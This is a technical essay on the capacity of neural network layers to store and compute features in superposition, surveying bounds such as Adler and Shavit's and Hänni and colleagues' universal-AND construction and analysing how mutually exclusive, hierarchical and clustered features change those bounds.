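# How mutually exclusive and correlated features change the computational capacity of neural network layers

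## Superposed features and the limits on computing with them

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. A neuron is one number in the layer's output, so a layer of width d, meaning one with d neurons, turns each input into a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog", and it is active on inputs that have the property. With one neuron per feature, a layer could represent only d features. Language models appear to represent many more. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted about twelve million interpretable features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, quote the researchers' view that the full number was probably orders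 of magnitude larger.

The usual model gives each feature a direction in the d-dimensional space. The set of features active on a given input is called the activity pattern, and the layer's output is the sum of their directions. A readout recovers one feature by taking a weighted sum of the neurons, with or without a threshold afterward. Each readout responds only to its own feature if all the directions are orthogonal, but the space has room for only d orthogonal directions. With more than d features, some directions must overlap, and the readout of one feature picks up a contribution, called interference, from the others active at the same time.

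Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound on the interference between m features in d dimensions. If every readout is scaled to respond with exactly 1 to its own feature, the average squared response to a wrong feature is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). When m is much larger than d, this bound is about 1/d, which corresponds to a typical response of about 1/√d, or roughly 3 percent for a layer of a thousand neurons. Random directions almost reach this bound, so a cleverer arrangement can reduce the average interference only slightly.

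Superposition depends on sparsity, k, which is the number of features active on one input or an upper limit on that number. An overlap of 3 percent between features is harmless when two or three others are active, but it adds up to serious interference when thousands are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the smallest example in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features share a single neuron; the first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. A positive value means the first feature is active, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel to zero. If each is active independently on 1 percent of inputs, that happens on one input in ten thousand.

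### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer can store many more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that a width of order k² log m is enough to give each of m features a linear readout that is accurate to a fixed error on every input with at most k active features. They also proved that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k), so the first bound is nearly optimal.

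The k² log m figure comes from assigning each of m features a random direction in a layer of width d. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, and the worst pair among the m overlaps by about √(log m/d). If the layer is wide enough to keep this worst overlap below ε/k, where ε is the acceptable error, then k active features add at most ε of interference to any readout. Solving for d gives k² log m/ε². Because the required width grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width when k stays fixed.

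Besides storing features, a layer computes new ones from them, which the next layer then uses. The standard test problem is the logical AND, which takes two features such as "hot" and "dog" and produces a feature that is active when both are. A layer can compute far fewer features this way than it can store. Adler and Shavit showed that, for tasks of this kind, a network with d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features.

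To state such results exactly one needs a standard for when a layer's output contains a feature. A loose and common one is separability by a plane. A feature is linearly separable if some readout has a higher value on every input with the feature than on every input without it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a stricter standard. Write a(x) for the layer's output on input x, and f(x) for the value of a feature, 1 or 0. A set of features is ε-linearly represented if each feature f in it has a readout vector r with

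|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x.

The readout may include a constant term. Its value has to land near 1 or near 0, and never in the ground between.

A layer may be unable to compute the AND of two features accurately even if each feature is linearly separable. For example, the inputs could be the points of a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the features could be "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". For each feature, a straight line separates the inputs that have it from those that don't, but inputs with both features can lie arbitrarily close to inputs with only one. A layer with finite weights maps close inputs to close outputs, so no readout after that layer can be near 1 for one of two such inputs and near 0 for the other. The AND of the two features therefore has no ε-linear representation for any ε below 1/2.

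A layer can make the AND separable on this square, although Hänni and colleagues use the same example to make the stronger claim that no layer can. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and it equals half their sum minus half the absolute value of their difference, which four neurons and a readout can compute. (This check is not in the paper.) The practical point still holds. Once two features have readouts within ε of the truth, a single neuron that adds the readouts and subtracts 1 gives their AND to within 2ε, whereas separability alone provides no such margin.

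### The universal-AND layer

Hänni and colleagues' main construction computes the AND of every pair of features at once. Suppose first that the m input features are not in superposition, so each is a separate input, and that at most k are active. Each neuron is a ReLU neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, or m(m − 1)/2 neurons in total. With weights of 1 on features a and b and a bias of −1, the neuron for that pair outputs 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

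The solution that needs fewer neurons keeps the bias of −1 but connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each. A feature has probability p = log² m/√d of being in a given neuron's subset. Each neuron then outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if that is negative. The AND of a and b can be read by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. There are about p²d = log⁴ m such neurons.

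When a and b are the only active features, every neuron in the average outputs 2 − 1 = 1, so the readout is exactly 1. When only a is active, each of these neurons outputs 0, so the readout is 0, which is also exact.

Now suppose a and a third feature, c, are active but b is not. The AND of a and b should be 0, but some of the neurons in the average also have c in their subsets, and a and c together make those neurons output 1. About p³d neurons have all three features in their subsets, which is a fraction p of the neurons in the average, so the readout is near p. If a, b and c are all active, the same neurons output 2 instead of 1, and the readout is near 1 + p. Each further active feature adds about p, for a total error of around kp. When neither a nor b is active, an error requires two other active features to share a neuron in the average, which is rarer still.

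To illustrate the scale with made-up numbers rather than the paper's, suppose a layer has a million neurons and ten thousand features, with p = 1/100. Any two features then share about a hundred neurons, and any three share about one. The layer makes about fifty million ANDs readable, and a third active feature typically changes a readout by about 0.01.

Since p shrinks as d grows, a wide enough layer brings the error below any chosen ε. Hänni and colleagues show that for fixed k a width of order log⁸ m/ε² suffices, which they write as Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde means that powers of log m are left out. Much of the eighth power is there to keep the number of shared neurons close to its average for every pair and every triple of features, so that the guarantee covers every allowed activity pattern. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. That is still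 fewer than the 500 billion pairs, but it is not a realistic estimate of how wide a layer has to be. For patterns drawn at random, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives sharp constants for a related problem in which each AND has its own threshold unit.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that the special wiring is unnecessary, because a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias makes all the pairwise ANDs readable by a linear probe, again at width Õ(1/ε²). A linear probe that works for "hot AND dog" is therefore not evidence that the network uses that feature.

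### Superposed inputs and deeper circuits

In a real network, a layer's inputs are usually another layer's outputs, which are already in superposition. The construction handles this by putting a readout for each feature before the random wiring and merging the two into one weight matrix. The neurons then receive approximate feature values instead of exact ones, so the layer must be wider.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how large d must be: Õ(√m/ε²) in its theorem and the larger Õ(m^(2/3)) in its abstract. A rough noise estimate, not taken from the paper, supports the larger figure for this particular wiring. Each neuron connects to about pm features, and each of those contributes an error of about 1/√d with a random sign. Because the signs are random, the total error grows with the square root of the number of features, to about √(pm/d). With p close to 1/√d, this is √m/d^(3/4),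 which stays small only if d is larger than about m^(2/3).

When layers are stacked, each layer also passes its errors to the next, where they can grow. To correct these errors, Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer after every AND layer. The correction layer writes each feature onto its own random set of neurons with random plus and minus signs, then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding removes any accumulated error smaller than a third. This works as long as the number of features stays below roughly d^(3/2), the same limit as in the noise count above.

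By alternating AND layers with correction layers, a network of width Õ(m^(2/3) k²) can imitate a Boolean circuit m gates wide, using two layers for each layer of the circuit. A network of width d can therefore imitate a circuit about d^(3/2) gates wide. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in m. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most k gates are active at every stage, so it is weaker than the guarantee for a single layer. Shi and colleagues add that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Hänni and colleagues guess informally that the true capacity is nearer to d².

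### Adler and Shavit's bounds

Adler and Shavit study a network that computes the ANDs of m′ specified pairs of features, in a specified order, rather than the AND of every pair. The same architecture must be able to handle any such list once its weights are set for that list. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

For this task, the paper proves that the weights must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits, by counting the different functions the weights must be able to specify. A network with a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight therefore needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. This bound applies even when only two features are active at a time, and it still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction, below half, of a specified set of inputs. The paper also gives a construction that performs the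 task without error in a constant number of layers, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. The abstract puts the logarithm under the root, which would match the lower bound, but the construction in the body does not achieve that. For a million computed features, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000.

The universal-AND layer does not contradict this limit, even though it makes about m²/2 ANDs readable with a number of neurons that grows only like a power of log m. There is only one universal-AND task for a given m, so the layer's weights do not have to encode which task to perform. The readouts select which ANDs to use and in which order, and Hänni and colleagues do not count the readouts as part of the layer. If the next layer has to receive a particular list of results, the weights must encode that list.

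The construction centers on what Adler and Shavit call an output channel. It is easiest to see in a special case where each input feature takes part in only one AND, such as when one output is "hot AND dog" and another is "ice AND cream".

The inputs are compressed, so each active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its own random set of about log m neurons. The network first estimates each feature by averaging over that feature's set. The estimate is at least 1 for an active feature and at most about 1/log m for an inactive one, whose set may overlap by chance with those of active features. Each output is then assigned a new random set of neurons, called its channel. When present, "hot" and "dog" each add 1 to every neuron in the channel for "hot AND dog". Every neuron has a bias of −1, so those in the channel hold 2 − 1 = 1 if both words are present and 0 if only one is.

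Channels overlap a little, which causes errors here too. If the text contains "hot" and "ice" but neither "dog" nor "cream", a neuron in both the "hot dog" and "ice cream" channels receives two 1s and wrongly outputs 1. The network reduces this error by averaging over the many neurons in each channel. It then writes the result onto a fresh random set of neurons and applies thresholds that turn small values into 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1. The output is a clean compressed code that another network of the same kind can take as input with no accumulated error. The estimates for all m features never exist as separate neurons, because the builder multiplies the large matrices together beforehand and keeps only the small square products.

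The noise left by compression determines the required width. For the simpler task of rearranging features, Adler and Shavit calculate that the small false estimates for inactive features add up to about m log² m/d² on each neuron. Thresholds can remove this noise if it is below 1/4, which requires d to be of order √m · log m.

Output channels suit features that take part in few ANDs. A feature that takes part in very many would have to write to all their channels, and so to too much of the layer. For such features, Adler and Shavit use what they call input channels, which are similar to Hänni and colleagues' wiring. Each input has one random code, and the AND of two inputs is computed where their codes overlap. The full algorithm counts a feature as heavy if it takes part in more than m′^(1/4) of the outputs, and it handles pairs of light features, pairs of heavy features and mixed pairs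 separately. Allowing k active features instead of two multiplies the width by a factor of order k · 2^k · log m, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. There is some evidence that it can. Adler and Shavit report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, the network appeared to compute all 100, giving each feature a sparse code over the neurons much like the random subsets above. Under the usual squared error, as Shi and colleagues recount, the network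 computed ReLU for only half of the features. These were toy networks with inputs simpler than language.

The proofs above allow any set of up to k features to be active together. This causes the trouble in the universal-AND layer, because any feature c can be active alongside any feature a. Features of real text constrain one another. A word used as a noun is not also a verb, every dog is an animal, and "December" appears with "Christmas" far more often than by chance. Some of the collisions that the proofs guard against can therefore never happen, while others must happen often. How well do the results of k² log m for storage, m^(2/3) for deep circuits and √(m′ log m′) for chosen lists of ANDs hold under these constraints?

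## What "independent features" means in the capacity results

Features can be independent in two senses. One is free combination, the assumption that every set of at most k features can be active together, however rarely. The other is statistical independence, which means that knowing one feature is active gives no information about whether another is.

"December" and "Christmas" satisfy free combination but not statistical independence, since a text can mention either without the other but tends to mention both. Features also can't be exactly independent in a model that strictly limits how many are active, for example by fixing the number at k. If each feature has some chance of being active regardless of the others, there is some chance, however tiny, that all of them are. Suppose ten of 1,000 features are active on each input and every set of ten is equally likely. A given pair is then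 active together on about 9 inputs in 100,000, where independence would give 10, because once one feature of the pair is active, only nine places remain for the other.

### Results that assume free combination

The worst-case results assume that features can combine freely, and they assign no probabilities to the features. Garg and colleagues require accurate readouts for every list of m feature values between −1 and 1 with at most k nonzero entries. Hänni and colleagues' single-layer guarantee covers every input with at most k active features. Adler and Shavit use a set U of admissible inputs and measure error as the fraction of U on which the network is wrong, so every input in U counts equally, however common it would be in real text.

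Upper bounds on the width a layer needs still hold when features exclude or imply one another, but lower bounds may not. A layer that works on every pattern with at most k active features also works on any subset of those patterns, so a width of order k² log m is still enough to store the constrained features. The proof of a lower bound, however, may rely on a pattern that the constraints rule out.

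The proof of Garg and colleagues' storage bound has such a step. It starts from the m-by-m table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. In a layer of width d, this table has rank at most d, and a theorem of Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large subset of the features. Using a result about graphs, they conclude that if d is too small, some readout responds with magnitude greater than ε/k to at least 2k features other than its own. At least k of these responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together, their interference adds up to more than ε and the readout fails.

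This last step requires that the features can be active in any combination. If the k features belong to one exclusive group, no input activates them together, and the readout may be accurate on every input that can occur. In that case, the proof does not determine how much width the layer needs.

### Results that assume random inputs

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses features that are fully statistically independent. Its models are small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each of the n features is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A particular pattern with j active features therefore has probability (1 − S)^j · S^(n−j), and the training loss splits into one term for each number of active features. As S approaches 1, the terms for zero and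 one active feature dominate. A single active feature is easy to recover because a ReLU on the output removes all negative interference.

That simplification depends on the features being independent. If features were only active in blocks of ten, no input would have exactly one active feature, so the easiest term would drop out of the loss no matter how sparse the features were.

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) choose k active features uniformly at random, so every set of k is possible and equally likely. They give each feature a random direction, chosen independently of the input. The interference on a readout is then a sum of about k small overlaps with random signs, and its typical size is √(k/d). For computing pairwise ANDs when k is small compared with m, this leads to a width of order k log m. An adversary who can inspect the directions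 before choosing the input can activate features whose overlaps with one readout all have the same sign. The interference then grows in proportion to k, and the required width rises to order k² log m.

The smaller figure does not require statistical independence. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a single activity pattern, which can be any set of at most k features, and only then chooses the feature directions at random. Without other noise, all m linear readouts are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

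d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

All the randomness here comes from the directions, so the frequencies and correlations of the features don't affect the failure rate. The same rate holds on average for inputs from any distribution, provided at most k features are active and the directions are independent of which features occur together.

Training can create such a connection. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" may end up with similar directions, so that the presence of one strengthens the readout of the other. This helps with ordinary text but works poorly for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

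### Exclusion, hierarchy and co-occurrence

The three kinds of dependence are simple to define using x_i, which is 1 when feature i is active and 0 when it is not.

- Features form an exclusive group if their values add up to at most 1 on every input. In some groups exactly one feature is always active, as with the last digit of a number.
- Feature c is a child of feature p if x_c ≤ x_p on every input, so that "dog" is never active without "animal".
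- Features form a co-occurring cluster if they tend to be active on the same inputs, meaning that each pair is active together more often than the product of the two frequencies. In the extreme case the cluster fires as a unit, and all its features have the same value on every input.

These structures can overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for methods for recovering features from a network, arranges its features in trees and sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. It can also make the children of one parent mutually exclusive, as "dog" and "cat" would be if each text mentioned only one animal. A separate setting adds correlations between features.

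Elhage and colleagues use two of the structures in their toy models. In a correlated set, the features are randomly either all zero or all active, but their values when active vary separately. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability S, and otherwise one feature, chosen at random, is active.

Mutual exclusion and hierarchy make some combinations of features impossible, so the features can't be combined freely and aren't statistically independent. Features that merely tend to co-occur aren't statistically independent either, but they can still be combined freely, since a text can mention Christmas without mentioning December. Features that are always active together fail both conditions, because none of them can occur without the others.

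Correlation doesn't measure these differences well. Two features that always fire together have a correlation of 1, but two mutually exclusive features that are each active on 1 percent of inputs have a correlation of about −0.01, close to the 0 of independent features. Features this rare would seldom fire together even if they were independent, so making them exclusive barely changes their correlation.

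Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often larger sets of features are active together. Suppose three features are each active on 1 percent of inputs, and each pair is active together on one input in ten thousand, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the features are independent, all three are active on one input in a million. But the same pair frequencies are possible if the three are never all active at once, or if the third feature is active whenever any two are, in which case all three are active on one input in ten thousand.

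How much this matters depends on the measure of error. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the average squared error of linear readouts, added up over all features. If M is the table of responses, I is the table for perfect readouts, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, then the error in the absence of other noise is

trace[(M − I) Σ (M − I)ᵀ].

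The formula assumes each feature has mean zero, which a constant term in the readout can ensure. It depends only on the covariances between pairs of features, so the three cases above have the same average squared error. But they can differ in how likely interference is to push a readout past its threshold, because that depends on how often several interfering features are active at once.

### One thousand features under three distributions

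A small example shows how the kinds of dependence differ. There are 1,000 features, each active on 1 percent of inputs, so ten are active on average. They follow one of three distributions:

- All 1,000 features are statistically independent.
- The features form ten exclusive groups of 100. Exactly one feature is active in each group, every member is equally likely, and the groups are independent of one another.
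- The features form 100 clusters of ten. Each cluster fires as a unit on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others.

The figures below follow directly from these definitions and do not come from any of the papers.

| | Independent | Exclusive groups | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of that number | 9.9 | 0 | 99 |
| Chance of 20 or more active features | 0.3% | 0 | 26% |
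| Chance that two features from the same group or cluster are active together | – | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that any other two features are active together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average number of active pairs | 49.95 | 45 | 94.5 |

The variances differ because features within a group or cluster depend on each other. Each independent feature contributes 0.01 × 0.99 to the variance, for a total of 9.9. In the exclusive groups, the number of active features is always ten, so the variance is zero. The slightly negative covariances between features in the same group exactly cancel the 9.9. For the clusters, the number of active features is ten times the number of active clusters, which has a variance of 0.99. Multiplying a quantity by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, so the variance is 99.

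Clusters therefore make a fixed limit k hard to justify. About 37 percent of inputs have no active features, another 37 percent have ten, and the remaining 26 percent have at least twenty. A guarantee for k = 10 does not cover that 26 percent. With exclusive groups, every input has exactly ten active features, so the guarantee covers all of them.

Exclusivity has much less effect on pairs of features. Of the 499,500 pairs, 49,500 lie within a group and can never be active together. The other 90 percent are active together exactly as often as they would be if the features were independent. Each feature can still get interference from the 900 features in the other groups, nine of which are active on every input.

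### Counting the possible patterns

The number of activity patterns a constraint allows also measures how much it restricts the features. The base-2 logarithm of this number expresses the measure in bits, and is the length of a binary label that could tell all the patterns apart.

If any ten of the 1,000 features can be active together, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible patterns, or 77.8 bits. With the ten exclusive groups, one of 100 features is active in each group, which gives 100¹⁰ patterns, or 66.4 bits. With clusters, the ten active features must form a single cluster, so there are only 100 patterns, or 6.6 bits.

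The exclusive groups save 11.4 bits, or 1.14 per active feature, and the saving stays small however many features there are. The number of ways to choose k features out of m is less than (em/k)^k. With k equal groups and one active feature in each, there are (m/k)^k patterns. Exclusivity therefore reduces the number of patterns by a factor of less than e^k, which saves less than about 1.44 bits per active feature. With a million features and ten active, it would save less than 14.4 bits out of about 177.

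The saving shrinks further if there are more groups than active features. If the 1,000 features form 100 exclusive groups of ten, and ten of the groups have an active feature, the constraint saves only 0.6 bits. Very unequal groups allow larger savings. If nine of ten groups have one member each and the tenth has 991, only 991 patterns are possible, but nine of the features are then active on every input and carry no information.

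Clusters reduce the number of bits more because one choice determines many features. If each cluster has s features, a pattern with k active features requires k/s choices instead of k, so the number of bits falls by a factor of roughly s.

A typical guarantee, which covers almost all patterns, can still be useful for mutually exclusive features but worthless for strongly clustered ones. Suppose a network is correct on all but a small fraction q of the patterns with ten active features. The patterns allowed by the exclusive groups are about one in 2,600 of these, so the network fails on at most about a fraction 2,600q of them. If q is one in a million, it is still correct on more than 99.7 percent of the allowed patterns. The 100 cluster patterns are about 4 in 10²² of the total, so the network could fail on all of them without noticeably changing q.

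Ordinary co-occurrence makes some patterns rare without ruling any out, so counting the possible patterns doesn't capture it. Entropy accounts for how often each pattern occurs, and is the average number of bits the best possible code uses to record which features are active. Over all inputs, the entropy is 80.8 bits for the independent features, 66.4 for the exclusive groups and 8.1 for the clusters. If the features in each cluster usually but not always fired together, the entropy would be between 8.1 and 80.8 bits.

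### From patterns to neurons

The width a layer needs depends on the decoder used to recover the features from its neurons, as well as on the bit count. Ten neurons with 256 distinguishable levels each can carry 80 bits, enough in principle to label any of the patterns above, but a given decoder may need more neurons to recover the features.

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of weighted sums. The list corresponds to the features and the sums to the neurons. A standard result is that order k log(m/k) sums are enough to recover any list of m numbers with k nonzero entries. This grows only in proportion to k, while the linear readouts of Garg and colleagues need a width nearly proportional to k². The decoder that achieves this is nonlinear. One version considers all the feature lists that would produce the observed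 sums and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value.

Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, extend the theory to lists where only certain patterns are possible. They build on a theorem by Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies. If there are P possible patterns with k active features each, and the weights are random, the theorem requires a width of

d ≥ (2/(cδ²)) · (ln(2P) + k ln(12/δ) + t),

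where c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the random weights then change the squared length of every allowed feature list by at most a fraction δ. Applied to sums of allowed patterns, the same property keeps different feature lists apart, so that a decoder can distinguish them.

The first term in the brackets is ln P, the natural logarithm of the number of patterns. The second is needed because the theorem lets each active feature take any real value, so the decoder has to recover k values even if it already has the right pattern. When features can combine freely, ln P is about k ln(em/k), which gives the standard result.

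For the example with ten active features and δ = 0.1, the second term is about 48. The first term is about 55 if features combine freely, 47 for the exclusive groups and 5 for a single cluster. Exclusivity therefore reduces the width given by this formula by about 8 percent, and clustering reduces it by about half. The paper does not cover exclusive groups of this kind. If the features in a cluster always have the same value, as in the example, one number describes the whole cluster and the second term is larger than necessary.

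Baraniuk and colleagues analyze two structures in detail. When K of N blocks are active and each block contains J features, a width of order JK + K log(N/K) is enough, instead of the JK log(N/K) needed without the block structure. In a tree where each parent has two children and every active feature has an active parent, k active features can form at most (2e)^k/(k + 1) patterns. Identifying the pattern therefore takes less than 2.5 bits per active feature, however large the tree, so a width of order k is enough. A concept such as "animal" has far more than two children, so there are more patterns to distinguish.

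These savings require a decoder that uses the structure. Baraniuk and colleagues adapt an iterative algorithm for this purpose. In each round, the adapted algorithm compares the observed sums with every feature direction and selects the allowed pattern that fits best, whereas the ordinary algorithm selects the features with the largest readings. The adapted algorithm then estimates the values of the selected features and subtracts their contribution before the next round. In tests on signals with a tree structure, it recovered them almost perfectly from 3k sums, while the ordinary version needed 5k. It tolerates small departures from the assumed structure, but for arbitrary patterns it needs the standard k log(m/k) sums.

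Other decoders can use the structure too. *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to Compressive Imaging* (2012) derives similar bounds for a decoder based on convex optimization. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes decoders that assign probabilities to patterns instead of ruling some out, which suits features that tend to occur together.

### Why a single readout may need more neurons

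A readout in a neural network is much simpler than these decoders. It applies the same weighted sum to every input, so it cannot subtract the contributions of whichever other features are active. It also cannot compare its result with those of other readouts. Suppose the readings for "noun" and "verb" are 0.8 and 0.6. A decoder that uses exclusivity keeps only the larger reading, while two separate readouts with thresholds of 0.5 mark both features as active.

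Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound, nearly quadratic in k, also applies when each readout only has to classify a yes-or-no feature correctly. Adding a threshold to a linear readout, using a constant and an activation function, therefore does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can store, at least when features can combine freely. Several layers in succession could do better, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out iterative decoding of this general kind. But the network would then use several layers to recover features that a single readout would make available at once.

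Pattern counting still yields a guarantee for linear readouts, though a weaker one. In Vompa's bound, random directions fail on a given pattern with probability at most 2m · exp(−dε²/2k). If there are P allowed patterns, the chance of failing on at least one of them is at most P times as large. A width of

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · (ln(2m/δ) + ln P)

is therefore enough for the readouts to be accurate on every allowed pattern with probability at least 1 − δ. (This extension is not in Vompa's paper.)

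Here k multiplies ln P, whereas the formula for structured decoders adds them. When features combine freely, ln P grows in proportion to k, so the width grows as k². The same holds for exclusive groups, where ln P is k ln(m/k). If only one cluster of k features can be active at a time, ln P is ln(m/k), and a width of order k log m is enough for every pattern.

For the patterns with ten active features and δ = 0.01, this bound falls by 12 percent with exclusive groups and by 75 percent with clusters. The example is too small for the widths themselves to be useful, since 1,000 neurons could store 1,000 features without superposition. The bound also assumes directions chosen at random, without regard to the constraints. Directions chosen to fit an exclusive group or a cluster could need fewer neurons.

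## Storing mutually exclusive features

For k exclusive groups, random directions need a width that grows as k², while directions chosen to fit the groups need much less.

### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues place three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so any two have an overlap of −1/2. Each readout computes the overlap between the layer's output and its own feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. When only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three overlaps are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the readouts recover the features exactly at any strength.

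If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the output is the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Different combinations of unequal strengths can also produce the same output. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, then has the same output as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue.

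When two features are active at full strength, the output for each is 1/2 instead of 1. A low threshold would still pick out the right pair, but their strengths would be wrong. If the three features are mutually exclusive, no two are ever active together, so two neurons can store all three without error.

The ReLU is enough here because no two directions have a positive overlap. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d such directions, for example two opposite directions along each axis. If an exclusive group has more than 2d features, some overlaps must be positive, and the readouts need a bias to remove them.

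### A hundred features on a circle

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for when a bias and a ReLU are enough to identify the active features in every pattern of up to k features. The test applies to yes-or-no features with directions of length 1, each read along its own direction. For each feature, the test adds its k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones. The bias and ReLU are enough if and only if this total is below 1 for every feature. For k = 1, the test only requires every overlap to be below 1, which is true of any distinct directions, so an exclusive group of any size fits in a plane.

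Suppose q exclusive features are evenly spaced around a circle. The active feature reads 1, its two neighbors read cos(2π/q), and the rest read less. A bias of −cos(2π/q) leaves 1 − cos(2π/q) for the active feature and zero or less for all the others, which the ReLU removes. (This works for four or more features.) To bring the active reading back up to 1, the next layer has to multiply it by

1/(1 − cos(2π/q)) ≈ q²/(2π²).

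For q = 100 this gain is about 507, and it magnifies noise by the same factor. An error of 0.001 in the layer's output can change the final reading by 0.5. A feature at 99 percent of full strength would disappear, because 0.99 is less than the 0.998 that the bias subtracts.

A decoder that compares the readouts tolerates about 32 times as much error as separate thresholds do. Neighboring points on the circle are 0.063 apart, so choosing the nearest one gives the right answer for any error below 0.031. Noise along the active feature's direction raises or lowers the neighboring readouts almost equally, so it cancels when they are compared with each other but not when each is compared with a fixed threshold.

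Adding a few neurons sharply reduces the gain. Seven neurons that each hold +1 or −1 have 128 settings, enough for a hundred features. Any two settings differ on at least one neuron, so their overlap is at most 5/7 when each setting is scaled to length 1. The gain is 3.5 instead of 507.

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) examines a memory built from such compact codes. It stores a sequence of symbols, with a separate group of log₂ D neurons for each position, where D is the number of possible symbols. The memory is perfect until the neurons run out, but a small amount of noise makes it fail completely. With random codes spread over the whole layer, adding neurons can compensate for noise.

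The width needed for a fixed accuracy depends on the readout. If a linear readout without a ReLU has to stay within ε of the truth, its response to every other member of the group must be smaller than ε. Garg and colleagues calculate that about 4 ln(q)/ε² dimensions are enough when the directions are random. Alon's theorem gives a lower bound of order log q/(ε² log(1/ε)) for ε between 1/√q and 1/2, even if a feature's readout points in a different direction from the feature itself.

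Even with a bias and a ReLU, the layer width d must grow at least in proportion to log q to store q mutually exclusive features with a fixed tolerance for noise. The q points that represent the features must stay at least a fixed distance apart, and the number of such points that fit on a sphere in d dimensions grows at most exponentially with d.

These formulas are useful only for large groups. With ε = 0.1, the linear formula gives about 1,800 dimensions for 100 features, far more than the 100 neurons needed to give each feature its own neuron. For 100,000 features, it gives about 4,600 dimensions.

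### One block per group

When m = kq features form k exclusive groups of q features each, with at most one feature active per group, we can divide the layer into k blocks of neurons, one for each group. Each feature has one of the nearly orthogonal directions described above within its group's block, and its direction is zero on all other neurons. Its readout uses only the neurons in that block.

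On any allowed pattern, the readout of an active feature is exactly 1. The readout of an inactive feature is off by less than ε if another member of its group is active, and is exactly 0 if none is. The other groups have no effect. One linear readout per feature therefore works on every allowed pattern, with a total width of order

k log(q)/ε².

This construction is derived here from the near-orthogonality result and does not appear in Garg and colleagues' paper. Their lower bound on the width needed for freely combining features is of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) at a fixed ε. Since m/k equals q, the logarithms of q cancel when the two widths are compared, and the saving is at least of order k/log k. The saving arises because fewer features can interfere with each readout in a block, where only one small overlap can occur at a time, than in a shared layer, where k small overlaps can all have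 the same sign and add up.

No other arrangement with linear readouts can be much narrower. Take any readout and find its strongest response to each group, leaving out the feature it is meant to detect. The sizes of these responses can add up to at most 2ε, because otherwise some allowed pattern would combine those of one sign into an error above ε. The squares of all the readout's wrong responses therefore add up to at most 4qε². A table of responses with m entries near 1 on its diagonal, and squares that add up to S, has rank at least about m²/S. When q is much larger than 1/ε², this means the width must be at least about k/(4ε²). The blocks are therefore within a factor of order log q of the best possible width. (This argument is also not from the papers.)

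For typical patterns, using separate blocks does not reduce the width needed. In a shared layer of width d, the interference on an inactive feature's readout is typically about √(k/d). In a block of width d/k, the interference comes from a single overlap, which is also about √(k/d). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random signs that Garg and colleagues apply to random directions, gives exactly the same width for both designs.

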